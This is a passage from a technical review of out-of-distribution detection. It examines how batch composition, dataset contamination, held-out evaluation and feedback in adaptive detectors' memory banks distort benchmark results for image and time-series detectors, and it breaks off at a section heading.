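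In the formula for the average log-likelihood, Song and colleagues write p for the distribution of the training data and q for the distribution of the test image, and they draw the other images in the test batch from q. In the experiments, each q is a single dataset, so an image of a house number is batched only with other house numbers, and a CIFAR-10 test image only with other CIFAR-10 images. Forming these batches requires knowing which dataset each image came from, which is the label the detector is supposed to find.

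### What a mixed batch could do

Song and colleagues explain their result with a two-dimensional example, which also shows what can go wrong in a mixed batch. In the normal data, the first coordinate is −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the second is always 0. In the anomalies, the first coordinate is spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. The model normalises the first coordinate and then measures how well the result fits a bell curve.

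In evaluation mode, the average log-likelihood is −2.84 for normal inputs and −1.92 for anomalies, so the model assigns higher likelihood to the anomalies. A large batch of only anomalies has a variance of 1/12. Training mode rescales it to a variance of 1, which lowers the anomalies' average log-likelihood to −2.38. Normal inputs in a batch of their own stay at −2.84, which is still lower, so only the size of the change between modes separates anomalies from normal inputs.

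Now put both kinds into one large batch, half and half. The variance of the first coordinate is then 0.54, and the layer stretches every input by the same factor. Stretching affects inputs far from zero the most, and those are the normal ones:

| Batches | Average change, normal inputs | Average change, anomalies | AUROC of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each kind in its own batch | 0 | 0.46 | 1 |
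| Half and half | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0 |

The same rule's ranking goes from perfect to completely reversed. The reversal also occurs with ratios of 0.1 and 0.9 when the test images are a mixture. Shuffling CIFAR-10 and SVHN together before forming the batches would test whether photographs behave this way, which a two-dimensional example can't show.

In the appendix experiment, the ratio of 0.15 is the share of test images in each batch, and the other 85% are training images. The test images in a batch are still either all anomalies or all normal. In a batch of 64, an anomaly therefore appears with about nine other anomalies, and a normal image never appears with an anomaly. Song and colleagues offer the experiment as evidence that the method works even when few of the test samples are anomalies, but it doesn't test that case.

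So the appendix doesn't answer the objection, although it shows that the method can work with a small group of similar anomalies among many known normal images. Even this weaker form of help matters a lot. With PixelCNN++ and a ratio of 0.15, the score did no better than plain likelihood on LSUN and worse than the single-image "unusual likelihood" score on SVHN. A stricter test would batch each test image only with training images, so that no one would need to know where any other test image came from.

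### Detectors that openly judge a group

A detector can legitimately score a whole batch if the question is about the batch. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa et al., 2019) tests whether a batch of inputs came from the model's distribution and gives one verdict for the whole batch. The test averages the negative log-likelihood over the batch and compares it with the average over the training data. It flags the batch if the difference, in either direction, is larger than for about 99% of batches resampled from held-out normal data.

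With Glow, another reversible model, the shares of flagged batches were:

| Training data | Test data | M = 2 | M = 10 | M = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

Larger groups help because averaging reduces the noise, as it did for the detector that averaged recent scores. They help little when the normal and anomalous averages are close. With CIFAR-100 as the anomalies for a CIFAR-10 model, the test flagged only about 20% of batches even at M = 150. For a model trained on faces, the CIFAR images as a whole were closer to the training average than new faces were, so no group size would have been enough to detect them.

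All of these batches came from a single dataset. A rough calculation suggests what mixed batches would do. Assume that the log-likelihoods of CIFAR-10 and SVHN follow bell curves of equal width, spaced so that the test flags 42% of SVHN pairs. (The same spacing gives 99.7% at M = 10, which fits the reported result.) For groups of 25, this gives:

| SVHN images in the group | Groups flagged (estimate) |
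|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 1.4% |
| 5 | 18% |
| 12 | 93% |
| 25 | 100% |

The test would almost never detect one anomaly among 24 normal images, and when it does flag a mixed group, it rejects the normal images too. Nalisnick and colleagues don't claim otherwise, but it would be a serious mistake to read "100% detected" as a result about individual images.

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Mean Discrepancy for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection*, average each channel of a classifier's internal activity over a batch and subtract the training-data average stored in a batch normalisation layer. The average size of these differences gave an AUROC of 0.999 without further training when each batch held four images, all from CIFAR-10 or all from SVHN. In a batch with one anomaly and three normal images, the anomaly would contribute only a quarter of each average, and all four images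 would get the same score.

That experiment was only a proof of concept. For their main results, Dong and colleagues score one image at a time, so batch composition doesn't affect the scores. They do this by training a small second classifier on the differences. In one version, its example anomalies are normal images cut into blocks and rearranged, so it needs no real anomalies. This version had an AUROC of 0.996 on SVHN and 0.901 on the harder CIFAR-100.

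A single image is enough because each channel has a value at many positions in it. Averaging over these positions is much like averaging over a batch of small patches that necessarily all come from the same image.

### Fitting a line to the test data

In *Test-Time Linear Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fan, Liu and colleagues classify each image individually, but use the whole test set to do so. Their method, RTL, fits a linear regression that predicts a frozen detector's scores from the network's features, then replaces each score with the prediction. If the frozen detector is overconfident about one anomaly, the scores of images with similar features can correct that error.

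The RTL paper acknowledges that its method needs a batch, and defends this by noting that researchers also need a batch to compute FPR95 and AUROC. The comparison doesn't hold, because a deployed detector has to accept or reject inputs and doesn't need to compute either measure. The paper's better defence is that normal inputs and anomalies may arrive together, as they do in its test sets. Each CIFAR-10 test combines the normal test set with 2,000 images from one OOD dataset, so anomalies make up about 17%. The share is the same on ImageNet, with 50,000 normal images and 10,000 anomalies.

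One regression scores the entire mixed set, so RTL can't gain from pure batches. It still cut FPR95 substantially when it started from the classifier's highest class probability:

| Normal data | Frozen | RTL |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.37% | 12.30% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.21% | 51.63% |
| ImageNet | 76.96% | 46.85% |

It doesn't always help. Starting from ODIN's scores on CIFAR-10, RTL raised FPR95 from 35.77% to 37.94% and lowered AUROC from 0.910 to 0.861.

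Fan and colleagues also tested an online version that receives the data in batches and adds each one to running totals, so by the end it has used the whole test set. On CIFAR-10, FPR95 was 15.06% with batches of 32 and 14.16% with batches of 1,024, but this small difference doesn't show that the method works on a single small batch. A regression on 32 images alone would probably leave the scores unchanged, because with fewer images than features it can usually reproduce every score exactly.

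The main experiments don't vary the share of anomalies. When anomalies are rare, normal images dominate the regression, so a good result with 17% anomalies doesn't guarantee one with 1%.

Their theorem offers little reassurance here. It assumes that the true scores are linear in the features and separate all normal inputs from all anomalies by some margin, and that the frozen detector's errors are independent. RTL then ranks every pair correctly, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the margin divided by the typical error exceeds the smaller of

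2√(2 ln(n/δ)) and 2√(2r ln(2r/δ)),

where n is the number of images and r is the number of independent directions in the features. But if the margin exceeds the first value, the frozen scores already rank every pair correctly with the same probability. With 12,000 images and δ = 5%, the second value is smaller only when r is 1 or 2. The theorem therefore promises an improvement only for extremely simple features, which real networks match roughly at best.

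### Filling each batch with patches of one image

*DisCoPatch* (Caetano, Viviers and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurement of how much pure batches, which are either all normal or all anomalous, help detection. It trained a network to distinguish real ImageNet photographs from imitations produced by a second network. It then tested the first network on pure batches of whole photographs, first with the averages stored during training and then with the statistics of the test batch. Near-OOD images resemble the normal data more closely than far-OOD images do.

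| Statistics used | AUROC, near-OOD | AUROC, far-OOD | Near-OOD, expected from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training averages | 0.384 | 0.345 | – |
| Batch of 1 | 0.649 | 0.709 | 0.649 |
| Batch of 16 | 0.902 | 0.911 | 0.937 |
| Batch of 64 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.999 |
| Batch of 256 | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 |

The last column shows the AUROC calculated for averaging as many independent scores as there are images in the batch, each as informative as the score from a batch of one, if the scores follow bell curves of equal width. The network does slightly worse than this until it reaches 1.000. Pooling weak evidence from many images that share a label is therefore enough to explain its apparent skill with large batches.

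Caetano and colleagues acknowledge that this setup is unsuitable for many applications, because all images in a batch must be of the same kind. Their detector, DisCoPatch, meets this requirement by filling each batch with patches of one photograph, so no one needs to know whether the photograph is normal. It cuts a 256 × 256 photograph into random 64 × 64 patches, normalises them together, scores each one, and averages the scores. A modified layer keeps the patches of different photographs apart, so the detector can process several photographs at once without their affecting each other's scores.

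With 64 patches per photograph, DisCoPatch averaged an AUROC of 0.951 on near-OOD images, compared with 0.897 for the best competitor tested. On far-OOD images it averaged 0.966, slightly below the best competitor's 0.978. On corrupted versions of normal photographs, which also count as anomalies in this test, DisCoPatch scored 0.972 and the best competitor 0.913. Near-OOD AUROC rose from 0.903 with 4 patches to 0.943 with 16, but going from 64 to 512 added only 0.002.

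Sharing statistics between patches accounts for only part of this performance. When Caetano and colleagues retrained the network with a layer that normalises each patch separately, AUROC fell by 0.023 on near-OOD images, 0.029 on far-OOD images and 0.110 on corrupted photographs. The larger drop on corrupted photographs makes sense because blur or noise usually affects the whole photograph, so every patch shows signs of it.

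Patches of one photograph also share its resizing and compression. The network never learns the names of the ImageNet classes, so a high score on unfamiliar objects may partly reflect differences in how the datasets were made. That would be a flaw in the benchmark's images rather than in how they are grouped into batches.

### Why rerunning normal data is not enough

ID reevaluation can't expose a detector whose only advantage comes from pure batches. If the detector keeps nothing from one batch to the next, it scores all-ID batches the same before and after processing a million anomalies. If the threshold accepts 95% of the ID data in such batches, rerunning them gives an ID reevaluation accuracy of 95%. Even the detector in the two-dimensional example passes this check, although a mixed batch completely reverses its ranking.

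The informative test uses batches that mix normal images and anomalies. A researcher can take a fixed set of both, set the threshold on all-normal batches, and score each image in batches where 0%, 1%, 10%, 50% and 100% of the other images are anomalies. The researcher should report the false alarm rate and the share of accepted anomalies for every mixture, as in the sweeps with adaptive classifiers. Mixtures with few anomalies matter most for ordinary use. If 1% of a shuffled stream is anomalous and the batches hold 64 images, an anomaly has no other anomaly in its batch 53% of the time, and a batch of 64 anomalies practically never occurs.

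A rerun is still worthwhile if the detector carries information from one batch to the next. The online version of RTL does, because its regression includes all earlier data. Batch normalisation can too, because in common software a layer in training mode updates its stored averages unless the user turns this off. A long run of anomalies can therefore alter a network that later returns to evaluation mode. Running the normal data in evaluation mode before and after the test would reveal that change.

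## Audits of what benchmarks reward besides recognising novelty

Suppose an adaptive detector receives an all-OOD stream of photographs that all have grainy noise from careless shrinking. It learns to flag grain, and its FPR95 on this dataset drops almost to zero. Rerunning the detector on the ID data reveals nothing wrong, because those photographs have no grain and it accepts as many of them as before. But it has not become better at detecting anomalies without grain.

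Popular benchmarks have had this flaw. *CSI* (2020), a paper on novelty detection, found such noise in the resized versions of LSUN and ImageNet that researchers commonly used as anomalies for CIFAR models. A score that measures only how smoothly an image varies from pixel to pixel can detect these resized images. *Out of Distribution Detection via Neural Network Anchoring* (2022) mentions resizing artefacts as one reason another team rebuilt its OOD benchmarks from scratch.

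Images from one source can also share a camera, a compression setting or a narrow range of subjects. Researchers can't list all such traits in advance, but they can measure how much a detector relies on them by testing it on anomalies from a different source.

### Holding out a whole OOD dataset

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, did this for detectors that learn from labelled ID and OOD images before the test and then stay frozen. They split the ID images and each OOD dataset into halves, one for fitting and one for testing. For each OOD dataset t, they fitted the detector in two ways:

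- In the within protocol, they fitted it on ID images and the first half of t.
- In the hold-out protocol, they fitted it on the same ID images and the first halves of all the other OOD datasets.

Both versions then scored the same unused ID images and the second half of t. The inflation is the average difference in AUROC over the OOD datasets:

inflation = average over t of (AUROC within − AUROC held out).

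The within protocol tests on fresh images from t, which shows that the detector hasn't memorised individual images. But a detector could still do well without recognising novelty, because a rule that flags grain works equally well on both halves of a grainy dataset.

The table gives AUROC averaged over 11 ImageNet networks with five OOD datasets, and over six CIFAR-100 architectures with six.

| What they fitted | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, held out |
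|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.891 | 0.891 | 0.808 | 0.808 |
| One constant, tuned on the target dataset | 0.899 | 0.894 | 0.823 | 0.808 |
| A linear rule on 13 summary scores | 0.921 | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.804 |
| A linear rule on all the network's features | 0.989 | 0.917 | 0.945 | 0.747 |

On ImageNet, the linear rule on all features appears to gain almost 0.10 over the unfitted detector, but only about a quarter of that gain remains when the target dataset is held out from fitting. On CIFAR-100, the held-out rule does worse than the unfitted detector. The effect on FPR95 is larger. On ImageNet, the rule accepts 4.98% of anomalies from a dataset used to fit it and 35.32% from a held-out dataset. On CIFAR-100, it accepts 26.20% and 79.84% respectively, compared with 72.72% for the unfitted detector.

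Lee and Kang found no inflation from the common practice of tuning a single constant on the OOD dataset that the benchmark designates for validation. AUROC changed by less than 0.001 on both benchmarks. They conclude that the practice is sound, but their comparison could hardly have shown inflation, because the validation dataset is not the target for four of the five ImageNet datasets and five of the six CIFAR-100 datasets. For those datasets, the ordinary result is already a held-out one. The comparison is still useful because it shows that a constant chosen on one dataset works about as well elsewhere as a constant chosen on several.

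Inflation depended more on whether the inputs showed which ID class an image resembled than on the number of fitted parameters. Increasing the parameters from 13 to about 540,000, with the same 13 inputs, raised inflation only from 0.019 to 0.036 on ImageNet, so it isn't ordinary overfitting either.

To test this, Lee and Kang measured the distance from each image's features to the centre of every ID class. One version of the detector received these distances in a fixed order, so each position always corresponded to the same class. The other received the same distances sorted by size. On ImageNet, inflation was 0.083 with the fixed order and 0.031 with sorting. On CIFAR-100, it was 0.168 and 0.068. The fixed order gave more inflation on all 17 networks. A plausible reason is that each OOD dataset tends to fall near particular classes. For example, photographs of unfamiliar plants may lie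 close to the flower and fungus classes, and a rule that counts closeness to those classes as evidence that an image is OOD won't help detect photographs of textures.

For a linear rule, they derive a formula for the effect. Let L be the distance between the average ID input and the average anomaly, in standard deviations. A rule fitted on the target dataset points directly from one average to the other and separates them by L. A rule fitted on other datasets points in their shared direction, at an angle θ to the first, and separates them by only L cos θ. The loss is therefore

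L × (1 − cos θ).

With L = 3, the first rule has an AUROC of Φ(3/√2) ≈ 0.983. On ImageNet, cos θ averaged 0.910 for inputs that hide the nearest class, which would lower the AUROC to 0.973, and 0.418 for inputs that reveal it, which would lower the AUROC to 0.812. The formula assumes that ID and OOD data have the same spread, but its predictions still had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured losses over 274 combinations of network and input.

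Fitting on more kinds of anomalies helps, at least up to the number available in these benchmarks. On CIFAR-100, with the distances in fixed order, held-out AUROC rose from 0.670 when fitting on one other OOD dataset to 0.761 when fitting on five. It was still rising at five, but remained below the unfitted detector's 0.808.

### What carries over to detectors that adapt during the test

The usual test of an adaptive detector resembles the within protocol, since the detector learns from the same OOD dataset that it is scored on. AdaODD compares features directly, and features carry information about which ID class an image resembles, so it uses the kind of input that showed the most inflation. The amount of inflation may be quite different for AdaODD, because it has to guess its labels and uses nearest neighbours rather than a linear rule.

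The within result is also more defensible here, because a deployed adaptive detector can keep learning. When the sorting machine is loaded with the wrong product, for example, recognising that particular product is useful. The within result then describes how the detector performs after receiving many anomalies of one kind, and the held-out result describes how it performs when a new kind arrives.

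Nobody appears to have measured how much adapting during a stream inflates a detector's score. The closest evidence comes from tests that run through several OOD datasets without resetting the detector, and their results conflict. AdaODD improved on later datasets, while TINS got worse. A researcher could measure the inflation by letting one copy of a detector adapt to half of the target dataset and another copy adapt to the other OOD datasets, with the same normal data mixed into both streams. The researcher would then freeze both copies and score the same unused images with each copy and with the original detector. If the second copy does no better than the original, adaptation has not helped it detect new kinds of anomalies.

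### Normal objects in OOD test sets

All these comparisons assume that every image in an OOD dataset is an anomaly. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) tested this assumption for the OOD datasets commonly used with ImageNet. They searched 400 random images from each dataset for objects from any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

| OOD dataset | Images that contain an ID object |
|---|---|
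| Places | 59.5% |
| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some categories duplicate ImageNet classes, such as "hayfield" in Places, which overlaps with the ImageNet class "hay". In other cases the ID object is incidental, such as a zebra in the "striped" category of Textures. Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as OOD only if it contains no ID object, even in the background. Judging images by their main subject would give lower contamination figures, but the hayfield images would still count as ID.

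When OOD test images contain ID objects, a detector scores better by rejecting images it should accept. On Places, a detector that accepted 95% of the images with ID objects and rejected every real anomaly would have an FPR95 of about 57%. One that rejected every Places image would have a perfect FPR95 of 0%.

AdaODD's FPR95 on Places was 33.6%. If Zhang and colleagues used the usual subset, which is the one in the table, AdaODD must have rejected more than two fifths of the images that contain ID objects, even if it also rejected every real anomaly. ID reevaluation misses this error. AdaODD still accepted 92.7% of the normal ImageNet images on the rerun after Places, probably because a hayfield photographed as scenery doesn't look much like the ImageNet pictures of hay. Because some Places images contain ID objects, "OOD" is not always the right pseudo-label in a supposedly all-OOD stream,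 even though the benchmark counts it as right.

The audit also helps to explain what Lee and Kang's linear rule had learned. SSB-hard is one of their five ImageNet datasets. A detector that responds only to novelty can't distinguish the images of ID classes in SSB-hard from other images of ID classes, so its AUROC there should be at most 0.584 + 0.416/2 = 0.792. But the rule averaged 0.989 over the five datasets, which means it scored at least 0.945 on SSB-hard. It must therefore have separated many images of ID classes from other images of ID classes. It may sometimes have done this by recognising subtypes, since SSB-hard contains rainbow lorikeets and "lorikeet" is an ImageNet class. When Lee and Kang held SSB-hard out, the rule's AUROC on it fell by 0.151, the largest drop of the five.

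Contamination also distorts comparisons between frozen detectors. In one example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a strong network recognises a pole beside a desert road and accepts the image, which the benchmark counts as an error. A weaker network recognises nothing and rejects the image, which the benchmark counts as correct. Removing the contaminated images from Species lowered FPR95 by 25.6 points for the highest-class-probability score, and by 33.2 points for a better detector based on distances between features.

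They then built a replacement called NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), which contains 5,879 images in 64 classes. They inspected every image themselves and left out ambiguous ones. Even their best detector accepted 98% of the Galápagos fur seals, which networks often mistake for sea lions. They also released 17 "unit tests" made of simple synthetic images. The same distance-based score, used with another network, accepted every plain black, white and grey image. A detector that does well on photographs may therefore still miss the black image produced by a covered lens.

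The current OpenOOD benchmark includes NINCO but also SSB-hard. *ICONIC-444* (2026) presents a new dataset of 3.1 million images for OOD research and mentions both kinds of contamination. It also criticises existing benchmarks for giving researchers no explicit control over how finely ID and OOD classes differ.

### Anomaly classes that lie among the normal ones

Another way to build a benchmark is to split one dataset by class, for example by treating nine CIFAR-10 classes as normal and the tenth as anomalous. All the images then come from the same source, which removes most differences in how people made them. But the tenth class may look too much like the others to count as "far from normal".

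In *Testing the Test*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) propose a check that requires no training. For each image, they calculate the share of its k nearest neighbours that belong to other classes, then average this over the dataset. They call the result "neighborhood class leakage", but it measures class overlap, not label leakage. They compared it with how often three standard detectors had an AUROC below 0.5, which means that they ranked the held-out class as more normal than the normal data. "Learned features" here come from a network trained only on normal images.

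| Dataset and representation | Neighbours from other classes | Results with AUROC below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, pixels | 24% | 3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, learned features | 23% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10, pixels | 76% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, learned features | 79% | 50% |
| Imagenette, pixels | 78% | 43% |
| Imagenette, learned features | 84% | 50% |

With ten equally common classes, random neighbours would come from another class about 90% of the time, so the CIFAR-10 and Imagenette classes are nearly as mixed as they could be. The check clearly separates these two datasets from Fashion-MNIST. However, it covers only three datasets, and it doesn't explain why learned features gave many more reversed rankings on Fashion-MNIST when the overlap stayed the same.

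Reversing the score would improve results on the classes below 0.5 but worsen them on the others. Choosing the right direction would require information about which class is anomalous. An all-OOD stream drawn from a single held-out class could supply that information, so an adaptive detector might improve a lot on each class without learning a rule that works for all of them.

*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a construction error that makes detectors look worse than they are. The paper's own benchmark treated a class as OOD although the model had trained on it and the detector's normal examples included it. AUROC was 0.326, but rose to 0.911 when the class was properly left out. A test for this error on 24 standard pairs of ID and OOD datasets flagged only one, which was hard for other reasons. The standard pairs are therefore free of this error, but the test does not check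 whether the OOD images contain ID objects.

### Predictable places and shares

In recordings from sensors and servers, a detector can sometimes find an anomaly from its position alone. *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, by Wu and Keogh, shows that always flagging the last point often works on the Yahoo recordings. A detector that does this would also easily pass reevaluation on normal data, because on a normal recording of 1,000 points it would raise one false alarm and accept the other 99.9%.

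The share of anomalies can also be unrealistically high. In a few NASA recordings in the same audit, a single anomalous stretch covers more than half of the test data, and in about a dozen others, one covers at least a third. A detector that averages recent scores would have an advantage on these recordings.

Wu and Keogh released a replacement, the UCR Anomaly Archive, in which every recording contains exactly one anomaly. They made some of the recordings by inserting a plausible anomaly at a random position. A detector only has to locate the anomaly, so its score is a simple accuracy figure. But the detector starts with the number of anomalies, information that few deployed systems would have. Wu and Keogh accept that false alarms on normal recordings need a separate test.

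Liu and Paparrizos, in *The Elephant in the Room*, call this "single anomaly bias" and object that real recordings often contain several anomalies. Their benchmark, TSB-AD, has 1,070 recordings from 40 datasets. Four people helped to remove recordings whose anomalies were mislabelled, badly placed or too common. Liu and Paparrizos also added single-sensor recordings taken from multi-sensor ones, keeping those on which existing detectors scored best. This helps to screen out bad labels but may favour anomalies that existing methods can find.

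*PaAno* (2026) uses TSB-AD because older datasets restricted anomalies to one per recording or to the end of the recording. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (2026) evaluates on 350 TSB-AD recordings and on the original UCR archive, so TSB-AD hasn't fully replaced the older benchmark.

The share of anomalies also affects some measures directly. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged inputs that are anomalies) and recall (the share of anomalies flagged). In *Anomaly Detection*, Fourure, Javaid and colleagues (2021) raised one method's F1 on a network-intrusion dataset from 0.102 to 0.971 by changing only the test procedure. The second and fourth columns below are calculated from their description.

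| Test procedure | Share of anomalies | F1, detector | F1, flagging everything | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set with 20% of the data | 20% | 0.102 | 0.33 | 0.736 |
| Add the anomalies left over from training, set the threshold from the test set's true share | 55% | 0.762 | 0.71 | 0.735 |
| Same, but with only 5% of the normal data | 83% | 0.940 | 0.91 | 0.735 |
| Same, with the threshold that gives the best F1 | 83% | 0.971 | 0.91 | 0.737 |

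Flagging every input as OOD gives a recall of 1 and a precision of π, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). This is higher than the detector's F1 in the first row and close to it in the others. On a test set containing only OOD inputs, it would be 1.

Fourure and colleagues recommend AUROC instead because it hardly changed, and they prove that it doesn't depend on the share of anomalies. Their proof assumes that the detector's score distributions for normal and anomalous inputs stay fixed, which may not hold for an adaptive detector.

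Liu and Paparrizos warn that when anomalies are rare, AUROC can look excellent even if the detector is of little use. In one of their examples, the AUROC is 0.97 despite two missed anomalies. They prefer a measure based on precision and recall that also tolerates small errors in timing. AUROC is the better choice for comparing frozen detectors across test sets with different shares of anomalies, but someone who has to respond to the alarms also needs to know how many will be false at the share of anomalies they expect.

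### From a shortcut to a detector that uses it

An audit of the data can prove that a shortcut exists, but not that a given detector relied on it. Wu and Keogh solved 316 of 367 Yahoo recordings with a single line of code, which shows that very simple rules can separate the labelled anomalies. But they found the settings for each recording by trying many combinations, so a detector without labels might not find the same rules. They also say that a more complex method tested on these recordings may still be useful.

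To test whether a detector uses a shortcut, a researcher has to remove the shortcut and run the detector again. For the grainy photographs, this would mean resizing the ID and OOD images in the same way and repeating the whole test, including adaptation. Bitterwolf and colleagues similarly scored detectors on the cleaned datasets. The hold-out protocol removes dataset identity as a shortcut, and researchers don't need to know which trait distinguishes the datasets to use it.

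One such comparison may not be enough if it involves retraining the network. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski, in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, trained the same CIFAR-10 network ten times with different random seeds. Its classification accuracy barely changed, but the AUROC of a frozen nearest-neighbour detector on SVHN differed by 0.50 between the best and worst runs. A drop after removing a shortcut is convincing only if it is larger than the variation between seeds, or if the same trained network produced both results.

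## Mathematical results on learning from an unlabelled stream

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no algorithm can learn to detect anomalies from in-distribution data alone unless the possible anomalies are restricted. Arguments for letting a detector learn during the test often start from this theorem. Zhang and colleagues, for example, cite it as a reason for AdaODD to use the test inputs. But the theorem doesn't cover detectors that learn from their own guesses, and later work shows that those guesses can be mostly wrong when anomalies are rare.

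### What normal data alone cannot teach

In the theorem, an algorithm receives n labelled ID examples and outputs a detector. Fang and colleagues call detection learnable if the detector's expected error approaches that of the best available detector as n grows. The same rate of improvement must hold for every permitted combination of normal data and anomalies, and for every share of anomalies in the stream.

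The two bell curves from Zhang and colleagues show why this fails when normal inputs and anomalies overlap. If the stream contains no anomalies, accepting everything makes no errors. If it is nearly all anomalies, rejecting everything makes almost none. An algorithm that sees only normal data must output the same detector for both streams. To do well on both, that detector would have to accept nearly all normal inputs and reject nearly all anomalies. It would then make almost no errors on a half-and-half stream, which is impossible because no rule gets below about 8.5% errors there.

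So in this version of the theorem, the missing information is the share of anomalies, which an all-OOD test reveals. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) later proved a similar result for AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of anomalies, so the missing information there is where the anomalies lie.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) showed in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that learning can fail even if normal inputs and anomalies never overlap and the algorithm may take as many examples as each case requires. The anomalies can lie arbitrarily close to the normal data, so a finite sample doesn't show where to draw the boundary. Learning becomes possible if a gap of some known minimum width separates the two, or if they don't overlap and one of them has a sufficiently smooth density.

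These conditions may well hold on benchmarks where the anomalies look very different from the normal data. When they do, according to Fang and colleagues, a nearest-neighbour detector approaches the best possible error as the ID sample grows, provided the inputs are bounded and the ID classes are learnable. AdaODD's frozen counterpart is a nearest-neighbour detector. The theorem therefore gives little reason to think that frozen detectors must fail on house numbers or textures, although it does rule out a single detector that works for everything.

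It does show that a detector needs something besides normal data, such as an assumption about the anomalies, some example outliers, or the test inputs. The result leaves open whether unlabelled test inputs are enough.

### What an unlabelled mixture adds

Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) had given a fairly encouraging answer in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*. They assume a sample of known normal data and an unlabelled sample in which a share π is anomalous. Write h₀ for the density of normal inputs, h₁ for the density of anomalies and h for the density of the unlabelled mixture. Then

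h(x)/h₀(x) = (1 − π) + π × h₁(x)/h₀(x).

For any false alarm rate, the best detector flags the inputs with the highest h₁/h₀. The equation shows that these are also the inputs with the highest h/h₀, as long as π is above 0. A researcher can therefore train a classifier to distinguish the normal sample from the unlabelled one without knowing π or guessing which unlabelled inputs are anomalies.

The value of π still affects how much data this takes. In their guarantee, the bound on the extra anomalies missed is proportional to 1/π, and the rest of the bound shrinks roughly with the square root of the sample sizes. Getting the same guarantee at π = 0.01 as at π = 1 would take about 10,000 times as much data. (This is an upper bound, so a particular problem may be much easier.)

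At π = 1, the unlabelled sample contains only anomalies, so an all-OOD stream is effectively a labelled dataset and the task becomes ordinary supervised classification. At π = 0, the normal and unlabelled samples come from the same distribution, and the classifier can do no better than chance. Blanchard and colleagues handle this case by adding a few artificial points spread evenly over the input space, much as Cao and colleagues later did with random noise.

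Their guarantee doesn't cover detectors like AdaODD, which learn from their own pseudo-labels. The bounds in *How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2024), which concern training on an unlabelled mixture before deployment, don't cover such detectors either.

### How a memory bank fills with errors

In *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the independent researcher Vishnu Bindu Balachandran models what happens when a detector stores its own mistakes. The main example is an OOD dictionary in the style of *OODD* (2025), which keeps the features of the test inputs that look most anomalous.

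Let ρ be the share of dictionary entries that are really normal inputs. Each batch changes it by

change in ρ = (entries added ÷ new size of the dictionary) × (share of added entries that are normal − ρ).

The share of new entries that are normal depends on ρ itself. A normal input in the dictionary makes similar normal inputs look anomalous, so the detector is more likely to store those as well. Balachandran models the average share of wrong admissions as a straight line,

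q(ρ) = a + bρ,

capped at 1. Here a is the error rate of a clean dictionary, and b measures how strongly old errors produce new ones. On average, the dictionary stops changing when its new entries are exactly as bad as its existing ones:

a + bρ = ρ, which gives ρ = a/(1 − b).

The same result follows from adding up the errors that earlier errors cause. An initial error share a leads to a further share ab, then ab², and so on. If b is less than 1, these shares sum to a/(1 − b). If b is 1 or more, the series diverges, and the dictionary fills with normal inputs however small a is.

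Fitting the line to 4.3 million admissions gave b = 0.947, which multiplies errors by 1/(1 − 0.947), or about 19. At this b, any a above 0.053 fills the dictionary entirely with normal inputs. The fitted a was 0.048, which predicts a dictionary that is 91% normal inputs. Across the four types of data, the fitted a is large enough to fill the dictionary completely only for documents, although Balachandran writes that it is large enough in every setting.

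The factor of 19 is an average over streams with different shares of anomalies, and it overstates the feedback in any one of them. An appendix gives separate fits, from which the last two columns follow:

| Anomalies in the stream | a | b | Errors multiplied by | Predicted share of normal inputs in the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 1.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 1.7 | 88% |
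| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 4.3 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 10 | 20% |

None of the four multipliers is close to 19. Balachandran attributes the steep overall line to the rule that adds a fixed share of every batch to the dictionary. Pooling points from different streams may be a simpler explanation. When a dictionary is near equilibrium, its new entries have, by definition, about the same error rate as its old ones. Points from streams with different equilibria therefore lie along the line q = ρ, which has a slope of 1, even if errors never cause further errors.

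The speed of the collapse also suggests that feedback is weak when 1% of the stream is anomalous. In bursty streams with that share of anomalies, the measured dictionaries were over 90% normal within a few batches. With b = 0.947, a growing dictionary that starts out clean would have to become nearly 500,000 times larger to get even halfway to its equilibrium.

When anomalies are this rare, the detector fails mostly because its fixed quota forces it to store normal inputs whenever a batch contains no anomalies. At a 50% anomaly rate, a detector with a clean dictionary makes few errors, but each one has more effect. A stricter entry rule therefore helps most when anomalies are rare, while breaking the feedback helps most at 50%.

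AdaODD has no such quota, so a batch of unremarkable normal inputs adds no suspected anomalies. Even so, by the earlier estimate for a stream with 1% anomalies, over 90% of AdaODD's first suspected anomalies would be normal images.

### The measured losses

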